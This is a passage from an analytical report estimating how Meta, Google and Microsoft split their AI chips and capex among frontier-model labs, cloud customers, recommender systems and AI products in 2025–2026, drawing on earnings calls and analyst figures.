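In early 2026 Meta's frontier lab and its ranking teams mostly used different kinds of model, which makes their work easier to separate. Li told a Morgan Stanley conference on 4 March that Meta was, by and large, not using the architecture of large language models for ranking and recommendations. Such models were "not a big part of the work", as quoted in Digiday's *‘Not a big part of the work’*.

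Zuckerberg had said in October that "three giant transformers" ran recommendations for Facebook, Instagram and ads. This need not contradict Li, because a ranking model can use the same transformer design as a chatbot without being a language model. A transformer can process a list of videos someone has watched as easily as a sentence.

Li described two exceptions. Meta used language models to identify what posts and videos were about, so that it could judge whether a person would be interested before many people had reacted to them. Threads, Meta's text-based social network, was also somewhat further ahead in using language models for ranking. Both are language-model inference for an existing product, so counting every language model at Meta as frontier work would slightly overestimate the compute going to frontier models.

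Digiday blames the slow adoption on a shortage of compute. Li, as quoted, instead called ranking with language models a longer-term research effort and said Meta didn't know exactly what it would look like. Both explanations may be true. Even if Meta knew how to do it well, a language model would need a lot of hardware to score posts for billions of people in the same fraction of a second as today's models.

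Li said that Meta was short of capacity and that its estimate 24 months earlier of how much it would need had been far too low. Meta was working towards its 600,000 H100 equivalents at about that time. Much of the capacity it was building in March 2026 would not come online until 2027 or later, and it had put some servers in industrial tents to get them running sooner. Li worried that Meta would still underestimate how much inference it needed.

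By October 2026 the separation was weaker. Li said on the third-quarter call that Facebook had finished introducing a new method, which borrows from language models, for finding candidate posts for its feed and Reels. It labels posts by meaning and generates a list of candidates directly, so it can find a good post before many people have reacted to it. The method covered about a quarter of the feed content that doesn't come from a person's friends and half of Reels traffic, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), an abridged Chinese translation of the call. It increased the time people spent watching Reels by 1%.

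The new method makes it harder to infer what a GPU is used for from the kind of model it runs, although it still isn't a general-purpose language model like the ones MSL develops.

### Capacity rented from other clouds

Meta's own data centres could not supply all the computing capacity it planned to use, so it rented more. Li said in October 2025 that in 2026 Meta would build its own infrastructure and sign contracts with cloud companies. Cloud spending was already contributing to its rising costs.

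Meta contracted over 5 gigawatts of capacity in the first half of 2026, not counting the data centres it builds for itself, according to *Meta Compute*, a SemiAnalysis article (Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart, 2026). At about 2,090 watts per chip, that would be enough for about 2.4 million GB200s, or 6 million H100e. That is more than twice what Epoch AI estimates Meta owned at the end of 2025. The real number will be lower because cooling and other equipment use some of the power, and the capacity will take time to open.

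The 5 gigawatts combines cloud contracts with colocation, in which a company leases space in someone else's data centre and can install its own chips. Meta may own the GPUs in colocated space and count them in capex, so a tally of owned chips would include some of the 5 gigawatts but none of what Meta rents from clouds.

Morgan Stanley's analysts expect Meta to spend about $17 billion on outside compute contracts in 2026 and $26 billion in 2027, according to *发布23天引爆消费级Agent！大摩深度解读“Muse 6大焦点问题*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site. The 2026 figure is only about 12% of Meta's planned capex, but that percentage understates how much compute Meta rents relative to what it buys, because capex buys equipment that lasts for years, while the $17 billion pays for one year's use.

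A rough adjustment is to spread the capex over the equipment's life. If 70% of $140 billion goes to AI and the equipment lasts five years, each year of use costs about $20 billion. By that measure, the compute Meta rents in 2026 is on a similar scale to the AI equipment it buys that year. The rented compute is probably somewhat smaller, since rent also covers electricity and the provider's profit.

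The capex formula leaves most of this out. If the rented chips went mainly to MSL, the lab's share of the compute Meta uses would be higher than its share of capex. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues claim that most of Meta's additional capacity goes to MSL and that most of it now comes through other companies. If "most" means well over half in both cases, a good part of the outside capacity must be going to the lab.

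SemiAnalysis sells its quarterly split of Meta's capacity to subscribers, so few outsiders can check its claims. The firm divides the capacity into MSL, other AI and non-AI, much as Li did in October 2025, and it agrees with her about where the growth is going.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also believe Meta thinks it can make its ads recommenders more than ten times as complex. That would take many more GPUs for training and serving, but probably fewer than ten times as many, because Meta can share work between candidate ads and make its software more efficient. Even if the recommenders grow a great deal, their share of Meta's GPUs could fall if the fleet grows faster.

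### Compute for sale

Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that Meta could also rent out spare compute or sell access to its models through an API if it built too much capacity. Outsiders were asking for one or the other almost every week, he said, but Meta had not yet offered either.

In mid-2026 Bloomberg reported that Meta might become a cloud provider. Some investors took the report as a sign of excess capacity in the industry and sold shares in smaller AI cloud companies. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think those investors misread it, and expect Meta to buy compute even faster because it can sell at a high price whatever MSL doesn't need.

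The model for this is a pair of deals in which SpaceX rented large amounts of compute to Anthropic and Google. The Google contract lasts three years, but either side can cancel within 90 days. Meta could rent out a cluster on those terms and take it back for MSL within a few months. At SpaceX's prices, 200 megawatts would bring in about $10 billion a year. The article predicted a deal soon, with Anthropic as the most likely customer.

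Two hundred megawatts could power at most about 96,000 GB200s, or about 240,000 H100e. That is a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates Meta owned at the end of 2025. If Anthropic rented these GB200s, they would be used for frontier work, but not MSL's.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also believed that Meta was in final talks with Anthropic for private copies of Claude. Meta would run these on its own hardware, at first for its employees and perhaps later for customers. If so, some of Meta's GPUs would be running a rival's frontier model, and it isn't clear whether that counts as frontier use or as an ordinary business expense.

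SemiAnalysis's "other AI" category includes these possibilities as well as recommenders. The firm reports a surge in this category in 2026, but some of that capacity may go to outside customers, so the surge does not measure recommender growth.

### Muse and the latest wording

On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent that can do tasks such as shopping and using a person's email and calendar. It followed Muse with Muse Wonder, which Meta calls its first frontier model. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by the third-quarter earnings call on 21 October, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day. Zuckerberg said that Meta was building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*.

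Citi's analysts estimate that a user of Meta's Muse agent needs four to eight times as much GPU capacity as a chatbot user. They assume that a typical user makes four simple requests a day and gives Muse 12 tasks, such as finding a restaurant, checking a calendar and drafting an invitation. Each task takes about eight calls to the model, which has to reread the whole conversation so far at each call. On these assumptions, one GB200-class GPU can serve about 500 daily users, as reported by 龙 in *Meta Muse对GPU和CPU意味着什么？*.

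At that rate, serving Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users in October would take about 5,000 GPUs, or about half a percent of the fleet Meta owned at the end of 2025. A billion daily users would take 2 million GPUs, or about 5 million H100e, more than twice that fleet. Meta hopes to make Muse at least ten times as efficient within a year, which would cut the requirement for a billion users to about 500,000 H100e. Citi's assumptions about how people use Muse are guesses, and its estimate for 100 million daily users ranges from 200,000 to 390,000 GPUs.

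Lab compute includes serving, so Muse could greatly raise MSL's share of the fleet even if MSL used no more compute to train its next model. Li expects the total cost of serving Muse to rise as it gains users, despite efficiency gains, according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026).

Muse also weakens the assumption that all non-AI spending belongs to the core business. Each user's agent needs a small virtual computer, which runs on ordinary processors. Morgan Stanley estimates that the processors Meta is buying in 2026 could run about 321 million of these at once. If a billion people each used Muse for three hours a day, an average of 125 million would be active at once. Doubling that for busy periods and adding a 20% margin gives 300 million, which the processors could just support. Meta needs many of them for its existing apps, but some of its spending on ordinary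 servers now goes to an MSL product. The formula would therefore probably understate the recommenders' share of AI capex for 2026.

Meta's spending plans have grown again. In its third-quarter results, Meta (2026) raised the bottom of its capex range for the year from $130 billion to $135 billion and kept the top at $145 billion. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter. Freedom Bunker calculated that the guidance implied about $59 billion for the fourth, roughly two-fifths of the year's total. Some of the hardware Meta buys in the fourth quarter won't run until 2027.

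Meta no longer tells investors that most of its capex is for the core business. In its October 2026 results, it said that its existing and planned capacity gave it flexibility to divide resources among "model training, core business growth, and the development and support of new products". It also said it expected its investments in MSL to take longer to pay off than those in the core business.

Zuckerberg made a similar point on the call. In 东方财富网's translation, he called training a large fixed cost that Meta should recover by selling as much high-margin inference as possible. Besides Muse, Meta can sell access to its models, a coding tool and other business services, and he said the same compute could serve all of them. He said he had not found a limit to how much compute the core business could use. Meta was also testing whether Muse Wonder, MSL's best model, could improve the recommendation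 and ads systems by itself.

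## Google: chips divided among Cloud, Search and ads, and DeepMind

Google has told investors that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which sells computing and software to other organisations. Neither Meta nor Microsoft has given such a direct figure. However, Google's figure does not show the split between frontier work and existing products, because both halves of its compute include some of each.

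### "Just over half", but of what?

The figure comes from Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google and its parent, Alphabet. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), she said about 60% of planned 2026 capex would go to servers and 40% to data centres and networking. She also said Alphabet expected "just over half of our ML compute" to go to Cloud that year. At a Morgan Stanley conference in March, she said "approximately half or just over half", according to Alphabet's transcript (2026). Epoch AI attributes to her a figure of around half for 2025.

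Ashkenazi did not say on either occasion in 2026 what unit she was using for "ML compute". It could be operations per second, chips, hours of use, power or cost. The unit matters because Cloud and the rest of Google use different mixes of chips. Ashkenazi said in March that Google mostly uses TPUs for its own work, whereas Cloud customers can choose between TPUs and Nvidia GPUs.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about 3.7 million H100e of TPUs and 1.2 million of Nvidia GPUs. If "half" means half of the fleet's operations per second, Cloud had 2.45 million H100e. If all the Nvidia GPUs served Cloud, the other 1.25 million were TPUs, or about a third of the TPU fleet. If Google kept some of the Nvidia GPUs for itself, Cloud's share of the TPUs was higher.

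If Ashkenazi meant half of the cost, Cloud would have 40% of the fleet's operations per second, rather than the 50% under the first reading. This assumes that every TPU costs 44% less than Nvidia GPUs of the same speed, as estimated for the TPUv7. The GPUs would then be a quarter of the fleet's speed but 37% of its cost, so the GPUs and about 780,000 H100e of TPUs would make up Cloud's half of the cost.

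It is also unclear whether she meant all the compute Google runs or only the compute it was adding. She mentioned the split while explaining how Alphabet allocates capex, which suggests she meant the compute it was adding. The difference is probably small for 2025 because Google's fleet grew so fast. Epoch AI estimates that it grew from 1.36 million H100e to 4.98 million during the year. If Cloud got half of the new compute but had only 30% of the old, it would have ended the year with about 45% of the fleet.

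The 2026 figure was also a forecast, made near the start of the year. Google can change the split, and Ashkenazi said in March that her team checks very often whether it needs to reallocate investment.

### What Google counts as Cloud

Ashkenazi described Cloud's products in March as AI infrastructure (TPUs and GPUs), AI services, core products such as security and data analytics, and Workspace, Google's office software. In a September 2025 presentation, Google Cloud (2025) listed TPUs, GPUs and Gemini together as products that customers pay for by use. The core products run largely on ordinary processors, so they probably take little of the machine-learning compute. The two main uses of that compute are accelerator rentals and Gemini.

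Anthropic and Meta are customers, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, confirmed on Alphabet's *2025 Q2 Earnings Call* (2025) that OpenAI is one too. Other customers, such as the trading firm Hudson River Trading, are not AI labs.

Epoch AI's figures give a rough upper limit on Anthropic's part of Cloud's half. Epoch estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, and that Amazon's Trainium chips drew slightly more than half of the power. The rest were TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, about 650,000 H100e in total, which Anthropic rented mainly from Google and Amazon. Even if Google had supplied all of them, they would have made up less than two-fifths of Cloud's half, which was about 1.7 million H100e of operational chips. The estimates have wide ranges, and Anthropic has expanded a great deal since then, but most of Cloud's half was probably being used for other work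 at the time.

Some of it ran Gemini for businesses. Companies can pay for Gemini through an API (the interface that lets their own software call the model) or subscribe to Gemini Enterprise, which gives their employees an assistant and tools for building agents. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said customers' API use of Google's own models had reached 16 billion tokens a minute, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. It had reached about 32 billion by the third quarter, according to Exame's *Dona do Google amplia queima de caixa* (2026).

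Processing ten billion tokens a minute may not need many chips. At 10 billion operations per token, the rough figure that Meta used for leading language models, it takes about 1.7 billion billion operations per second. About 3,300 H100s could do that if each achieved 500 trillion operations per second, a quarter of its peak.

That estimate is certainly too low, because the largest models need many more operations per token and chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for memory. If it is too low by a factor of 50, the API needed about 170,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or a tenth of Cloud's half. This leaves out Gemini Enterprise and the AI features in Workspace, but it suggests that chip rental accounted for much more of Cloud's compute than Gemini did.

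The balance may have shifted since then. Pichai said in April 2026 that AI products for businesses had become Cloud's main source of growth for the first time, and that revenue from products built on Google's generative models had grown by nearly 800% in a year. He did not say how large that revenue was, so it could still be small.

### Search, YouTube, ads and DeepMind

In February Ashkenazi named four purposes for Alphabet's investment in AI capacity: serving Cloud customers, developing frontier models at DeepMind, improving products and advertising in Google Services (the division that includes Search and YouTube), and supporting Other Bets (newer businesses such as the self-driving company Waymo). Alphabet has not said how it divides the compute that doesn't go to Cloud among the other three.

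Google Services uses some of its compute to run Gemini for the public. By mid-2025, AI Overviews had more than two billion users. AI Mode, a conversational form of Search, had passed a billion monthly users by July 2026, according to a transcript of Alphabet's second-quarter call (Alphabet, 2026). The Gemini app had 950 million then and about a billion by October. Epoch AI's definition counts the compute for all three products as lab compute, even though Google builds AI Overviews and AI Mode to keep people using Search.

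User numbers are a poor guide to how many chips these products need, partly because Google keeps making them cheaper to run. Pichai said in April that the cost of the main AI responses in Search had fallen by more than 30% since Google moved them to Gemini 3. In July he said AI Mode's responses cost less than at any time since launch, although Google had added more advanced features.

Google also needs accelerators to rank ads and recommend videos. Ashkenazi said on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that investment in AI was helping to power YouTube's recommendations. Alphabet has published nothing in its earnings calls like Meta's reports on individual recommenders, so the compute behind Google's recommenders is harder to estimate.

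Google's use of Gemini in ads also makes it harder to separate ranking models from frontier models. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said in April that the company was deploying Gemini across its entire ads infrastructure. Gemini helps match what a person wants with an advertiser's products, and it chooses which businesses to promote on Google Maps. A similar use of language models at Meta would count as part of the core business. An estimate that assigns all of Google's Gemini inference to DeepMind would include part of the ads system.

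This could be a large or a tiny amount of compute, depending on whether Gemini scores every candidate ad during a search or only describes each ad once for a smaller model to use later. Schindler's examples don't show which is more common.

The rest goes to DeepMind's research and training. Alphabet reports most of the cost of this shared AI research under "Alphabet-level activities", separately from the results of Google Services and Cloud.

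The table places each use where Alphabet reports the business. It shows why "half to Cloud" can't be read as "half to existing products".

| Use of the chips | Cloud or elsewhere | Does it develop or run DeepMind's models? |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs and GPUs rented to Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Cloud | No |
| Other developers' models that Google hosts for businesses | Cloud | No |
| Gemini API and Gemini Enterprise | Cloud | Yes |
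| AI features in Workspace | Cloud | Mostly |
| AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app | Elsewhere | Yes |
| Ad ranking and YouTube recommendations | Elsewhere | Partly |
| DeepMind's research and training | Elsewhere | Yes |
| Waymo and other newer businesses | Elsewhere | Unclear |

### What TPUs were doing before Gemini

Google's engineers used to publish a breakdown of TPU work by type of model. Their 2017 paper on the first TPU, which could only run inference, gives the shares for July 2016. Simple layered networks, the kind Google then used for ranking, accounted for 61% of the TPUs in use. Recurrent networks, which Google used for tasks such as translation, accounted for 29%, and image networks for 5%.

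The 2023 paper on the fourth-generation TPU covers training over 30 days in October 2022. Transformers used 57% of the chips, with large language models alone using 31%, and recommendation models used 24%. Large language models were already the largest single use in training a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

These figures can't be combined into a trend, because one set covers inference and the other covers training. They are also a poor guide to 2026, because Google has since launched Gemini, put it into Search and rented far more TPUs to outside companies. The 24% does show that recommenders used a good share of Google's newest training chips quite recently, when its fleet was much smaller. The same number of chips would be a much smaller share today, but Google may have expanded its recommenders, as Meta has.

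### Who gets chips when there are too few

On the April 2026 call, an analyst asked Pichai how he decided which projects got capacity. He said Google starts with what it needs for frontier research and development, including the compute to train its models. He called this a core principle because DeepMind's models are the foundation for everything else the company does. Google also makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud, and tries to allocate compute across them.

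Pichai added that Google was short of compute and that Cloud's revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand. This fits his earlier remark that Cloud was giving up short-term revenue to support frontier development.

Ashkenazi said in March that her team adds up the demand from Google's own divisions and from outside customers, and asks what return each investment would bring. Some returns are near and fairly certain, while others are distant, as Waymo's were ten years ago. Alphabet then decides how much to spend in total, and after that who gets it. She treats Gemini and the other frontier models as a layer that supports the whole company, so DeepMind doesn't have to justify its chips with its own revenue.

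Although DeepMind comes first, its share depends partly on how much Google's executives decide it needs, because a frontier lab can always use more compute. Cloud also has a strong claim on new spending. When Alphabet raised its 2025 capex plan from $75 billion to $85 billion, Ashkenazi said the main reason was demand from Cloud customers.

Accounts from inside Google are less reassuring than Pichai's. Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported in May that the company's chips have become so valuable that its own AI researchers have to wait in line for them. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, argues that Google no longer has enough TPUs to sell chips, host competitors' models and do its own frontier research at the same time. It says Google has been adding well over a gigawatt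 of AI capacity in 2026. At the average efficiency of Google's TPU fleet, a gigawatt is about a million H100e, a fifth of the compute the company owned at the end of 2025.

The Next Web also treats the departure of researchers as a sign of strain. That is weak evidence, since people also leave for higher pay or to start companies. The queue for chips is stronger evidence, but it doesn't contradict Pichai. Google could still be putting frontier development first, in the sense of reserving plenty of chips for its main Gemini training runs, even if individual researchers wait weeks to test an idea.

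Contracts also limit how far Google can favour its lab. Cloud's backlog, the work customers have ordered but Google hasn't yet delivered, was $462 billion at the end of March 2026. Alphabet expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within two years, or about $115 billion a year, while Cloud's revenue was running at $80 billion a year. So Google had promised customers substantially more than it was delivering, and it can't easily divert that capacity to its researchers. Not all of the backlog is for accelerators, but Ashkenazi said demand for AI products was the main reason it had grown.

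Within those limits, Google has some flexibility in how it uses its TPUs. Ashkenazi said that it can shift capacity to wherever it is needed because most of its own work runs on TPUs. Its Nvidia GPUs are less useful for this, since Google trained Gemini on TPUs and would have to adapt its software to use the GPUs. Cloud and DeepMind therefore compete mostly for TPUs, and they can trade less capacity than the size of Google's fleet suggests.

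### SemiAnalysis's claim and Gemini 4

In August 2026, as several senior people were leaving DeepMind and Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as its leader, SemiAnalysis' *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* said DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab". It said SemiAnalysis had reached that view months earlier because of poor compute allocation and departures from the reinforcement learning teams. It put the odds of Google having the best model again at zero, and named Google Cloud as the biggest beneficiary.

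Google had begun training Gemini 4 by then. Pichai told investors in July that the company had started its most ambitious pre-training run yet. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. KultureGeek's *Alphabet : des résultats record au troisième trimestre 2026* (2026) reports that Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn and Gemini 4 Carbon a few weeks later.

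These releases count against the strongest form of the claim. A lab that trains its largest model yet and releases two versions of it within weeks has not run out of compute, and "zero" was always an implausible probability for a company with Google's resources. But the releases don't refute the narrower complaint about allocation, because Google could have freed enough chips for one very large run by taking them from experiments, reinforcement learning or serving. The damage would show up in later models. Launching a model also doesn't prove that it is the best available.

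DeepMind could also be getting more compute every year while its researchers feel more short of it. Suppose Google's fleet doubles in 2026 and Cloud's share rises from 50% to 60%. The compute left for everything else still grows by 60%. If DeepMind's share of that remainder stays the same, its compute also grows by 60%, but it may fall behind rivals whose compute more than doubles, including some that would be renting the extra chips from Google.

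SemiAnalysis gave no figure for DeepMind's compute when it made the claim, so outsiders can't tell which of these situations it meant. It had earlier estimated, in a figure Epoch AI cites, that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute. If DeepMind was still near that level in August, its allocation could probably be called poor only in comparison with what its leaders wanted.

### TPU sales and rented GPUs

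Cloud has grown much faster than the rest of Google during 2026. Its revenue rose 48% year over year in the last quarter of 2025 and 63% in the first quarter of 2026. Pichai (2026) reported 82% growth for the second quarter in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. In the third quarter, Cloud revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Google Services grew 11%.

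Revenue is too rough a guide to conclude that Cloud now takes well over half of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's fleet grew to 3.7 times its size during 2025, while Cloud's quarterly revenue grew by less than half. Cloud's revenue also includes office software and, since March 2026, the security company Wiz. Prices change too, so revenue can rise without customers using more compute.

Sales of TPUs make revenue an even less reliable guide to how Google divides its chips. Google used to keep nearly all its TPUs in its own data centres and rent out time on them. In April 2026 Pichai said Google would begin delivering TPUs to a few customers' own data centres, which trading firms and some frontier labs, among others, had wanted. He argued that larger production runs would lower Google's costs and help it pay for the next generation of chips.

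Ashkenazi expected only a small part of the revenue from these agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. By October, though, Alphabet was naming sales of TPU systems as one of the reasons for Cloud's growth, and Exame describes their contribution as significant. These accounts are compatible, because a small part of very large contracts can still be a lot of money in one quarter. Ashkenazi had warned that this revenue would fluctuate depending on when Google ships the chips.

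When a TPU rental contract ends, Google can give the chips to DeepMind, but it can't do that with TPUs it has sold. Sales still count as Cloud revenue, even though Google doesn't own or run the hardware afterwards.

This creates another ambiguity in the split. If Google obtained 8 million H100e, sold 1 million and gave Cloud 51% of the 7 million it kept, Cloud would have 3.57 million, and Ashkenazi could correctly say "just over half". Adding the 1 million sold brings the total to 4.57 million, or 57% of everything Google obtained. The 51% figure is better for estimating what Google can use itself, and the 57% figure is better for judging how much of its chip supply went to outside demand.

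Google now also rents computing power from SpaceX, under a contract that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe. If SpaceX's clusters were all GB200s, its prices would come to at least $12 an hour for each one, compared with a typical rate of $3.30 in August 2025. The clusters may contain faster chips, and customers usually pay extra for the right to leave early. Even so, Google designs its own cheap accelerators and would be unlikely to pay such prices unless it was very short of them.

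The rented GPUs can give DeepMind more compute even if Google assigns them to Cloud. If they go to Cloud customers who want Nvidia hardware, Google can keep more of its TPUs for Gemini. Someone who saw only the rental contract would count the GPUs as serving Cloud and miss this effect.

Neither Asianet Newsable nor TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) mentions a new split in its report on the October results. Alphabet kept its 2026 capex forecast at $195 billion to $205 billion, $20 billion above its forecast in February, when Ashkenazi gave the "just over half" figure. She expects another significant increase in 2027. Since February, Google has sold TPUs outright and Cloud's growth rate has more than doubled, so the actual share for 2026 could differ from her figure by several percentage points.

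## Microsoft: GPUs for Azure customers, Copilot and its own models

Microsoft has not given investors a figure comparable to Google's, which puts Cloud's share at about half. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, has said what the company buys chips for and in what order it allocates them. The closest Microsoft has come to quantifying the split is her rough estimate, in January 2026, of how fast its cloud platform, Azure, would have grown if it had received all the newest GPUs.

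### Three uses for new GPUs

Hood said in October 2025 that Microsoft was buying GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs) for Azure customers, for its own apps and AI products, and for research by its product teams, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft CEO speaks of global cloud factory as Azure stalls*. Microsoft was also replacing old servers and networking equipment.

Azure customers can rent GPUs directly or use Foundry, a service for building software on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Microsoft's own AI products, which it calls first-party applications, are mainly the Copilots. These assistants work inside its office software, Microsoft 365, and on GitHub, its site for programmers, among other places. "Research by product teams" is the vaguest of the three, since it could include anything from a small speech model to a very large language model.

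On the January call (Microsoft, 2026), Hood said that Microsoft first provides for the growth of Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then for research and development, and gives the remainder to Azure. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, explained that a Copilot customer is as important to win as an Azure customer, so Microsoft doesn't want to maximise one business at the expense of the others. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes him as saying in October that Microsoft had to fund its own research and model capability, and that he felt better each time it turned some business down.

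This differs from Google, where Sundar Pichai says planning starts with frontier research. But Hood's order of priority is probably less strict than it sounds. Later on the same call, she said that Microsoft had already sold some GPUs to its largest customers for their entire useful life. Microsoft can't take those GPUs back when Copilot gets busier, so Azure gets more than what the other teams leave over.

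### What counts as a short-lived asset

Each quarter Hood also divides capex into short-lived assets, mostly GPUs and CPUs, and long-lived ones, mostly data-centre sites. The short-lived share was roughly half in the quarter ending in September 2025. It has since risen to about three-quarters, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026).

| Quarter ending | Capex | Short-lived share | Short-lived spending |
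|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $34.9 billion | about half | $17 billion |
| December 2025 | $37.5 billion | about two-thirds | $25 billion |
| March 2026 | $31.9 billion | about two-thirds | $21 billion |
| June 2026 | $41.0 billion | about two-thirds | $27 billion |
| September 2026 | $45.2 billion | about three-quarters | $34 billion |

The share measures how much Microsoft spends on equipment that wears out quickly, but not who uses it. These short-lived assets include GPUs rented to a bank, GPUs running Copilot and GPUs training a new model, as well as the CPUs that run ordinary websites and databases.

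The share of capex that goes to short-lived assets can also change without any change in how chips are used. The September 2025 quarter included $11 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data-centre sites, and the next quarter included $6.7 billion. Without the leases, short-lived assets would have been about 73% of capex in the September quarter and 81% in the next. So the timing of leases accounts for about half of the rise from one-half to two-thirds.

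The latest rise has a similar problem. In July 2026 Microsoft began assuming that its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. As a result, many future leases no longer count as capex, and Hood cut the capex forecast for calendar 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion without changing the underlying plans. If two-thirds of the $190 billion was for short-lived equipment, the same equipment would be about 72% of $175 billion. Higher component prices also raise the short-lived share without adding chips. In April, Hood attributed about $25 billion of the year's planned capex to higher prices, according to Microsoft (2026).

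### The Azure growth that Microsoft gave up

On the January call, an analyst told Hood that investors were worried because capex was growing faster than they expected and Azure perhaps a little slower. She replied that they should read her Azure forecasts as a guide to how much capacity Microsoft had allocated to Azure. She said that if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in its first two fiscal quarters, July to December 2025, Azure's growth rate "would have been over 40" percent.

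The KPI is Azure's growth rate. Azure's revenue in the December quarter was 39% higher than a year earlier, or 38% excluding the effect of exchange rates. Hood didn't say which measure she was using, but her Azure forecasts exclude exchange-rate effects. So Microsoft gave up more than one percentage point of growth by the first measure, or more than two by the second.

The dollar value of a point of Azure growth depends on Azure's revenue a year earlier. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that Azure's revenue had passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026, up 41%. That implies about $71 billion for the previous year, or nearly $18 billion a quarter, so one point of growth is worth about $180 million a quarter. Azure's quarterly revenue, which Microsoft now publishes, gives a similar answer. It was $33.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter, up 48%, which implies $22.4 billion in the September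 2025 quarter. If revenue was $24 billion in the December 2025 quarter, that quarter's 39% growth was from a base of about $17.3 billion.

A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so $180 million a quarter is about $82,000 an hour. That would rent 63,000 H100e at $1.30 per H100e-hour, the 2025 rental price used earlier, or 51,000 at $1.60, the top of Epoch AI's range.

Two points of growth would therefore take about 126,000 H100e at the lower price if every chip worked for the whole quarter, but some of the new GPUs can't have done so. If half of them came online by the end of September and the rest arrived evenly during the December quarter, the average chip would have worked for 75% of it. Microsoft would then have needed about 84,000 H100e for one point of growth or 169,000 for two.

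Microsoft hasn't said how many GPUs came online in those six months, so the table assumes a round one million H100e. The figure is plausible because that much compute in GB200s would draw about 830 megawatts, and Microsoft said it added nearly a gigawatt of total capacity in the December quarter alone. The table shows how fast Azure would have grown if it had also received the chips that Microsoft kept for other uses.

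| Share of new GPUs kept from Azure (illustrative) | H100e | Azure revenue given up in the quarter | Azure growth, as reported | Azure growth, constant exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | $0.2 billion | 40.2% | 39.2% |
| 25% | 250,000 | $0.5 billion | 42.0% | 41.0% |
| 50% | 500,000 | $1.1 billion | 44.9% | 43.9% |
| 75% | 750,000 | $1.6 billion | 47.9% | 46.9% |

Hood's statement is true in every row except the first row at constant exchange rates. The smallest diverted share that fits her statement is about 8% if she meant reported growth and 17% if she meant growth at constant exchange rates. Her statement sets no upper limit on the share, because she said only "over 40".

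I guess the true figure was in the low forties, which at these prices would mean that Microsoft kept between a tenth and a third of the new GPUs. She was answering a worry about slow growth, so if the figure had been 48%, she probably would have said something stronger than "over 40". This is weak evidence, though, because finance chiefs also avoid giving numbers that investors will turn into forecasts.

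The minimum depends on the rental price. Azure customers often buy storage, databases and software along with GPU time, and customers who pay by the token may bring in more per chip than those who rent chips. If Azure earned $2.60 per H100e-hour, the minimum would fall to about 4% or 8%.

The calculation also leaves out the GPUs Microsoft had installed before July 2025, many of which were presumably already running Copilot. It combines Copilot with research, so even if Hood had said "44.9%", we would know how much Microsoft kept for itself but not how much of that went to developing models.

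### Microsoft's own models

In August 2025 Microsoft said it had trained MAI-1-preview, an early model in its own MAI series, on about 15,000 H100s. That is close to the 16,000 that Meta used for the largest version of Llama 3, one of the biggest known training runs of 2024, but only 1.5% of the million H100e assumed above. As at Meta, though, a single training run is a poor measure of a lab's compute.

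By July 2026 Microsoft had announced more than a dozen new MAI models, for images, voice, transcription, coding and security. They include MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Nadella described what the models do and how much they save, but did not say how large their training runs were.

Microsoft builds its own models largely to make existing products cheaper to run. It says that one MAI voice model cut GPU costs by 89% in Dynamics 365, its business software, and that an image model cut them by up to 84% in PowerPoint. Millions of developers have used a small MAI coding model in GitHub Copilot, and Nadella said the same model matches GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at a much lower cost. Microsoft made these comparisons itself, on tasks it chose, but they suggest that its research can free up chips as well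 as use them.

Most of these models are specialised and fairly small, so they aren't frontier models in the usual sense, though MAI-Thinking-1 comes closer. If frontier development means only work on Microsoft's most capable general-purpose models, it probably uses a small part of the company's research compute, and an even smaller part of the GPUs Microsoft keeps for its own use instead of renting to Azure customers.

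Some of that work also runs on chips that outside estimates leave out. In January Microsoft began using its own accelerator, Maia 200. It said the chips would go first to its superintelligence team, which works on the most advanced models, to run models and generate synthetic training data. By July the chips were running OpenAI's models as well as MAI models, so even a count of Maia chips wouldn't measure Microsoft's own frontier work.

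Microsoft's accounts don't help much either, because they report research compute under operating expenses, along with salaries, data, marketing and other costs of running the company. In July Hood forecast about $17 billion of these expenses for the next quarter. If I assume that a GPU costs Microsoft about $1 per H100e-hour to own and run, a million H100e used for research would cost $2.2 billion a quarter, or 13% of the total, and 100,000 would cost about 1%. Either amount could be included in the total without standing out.

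### Frontier labs that rent from Azure

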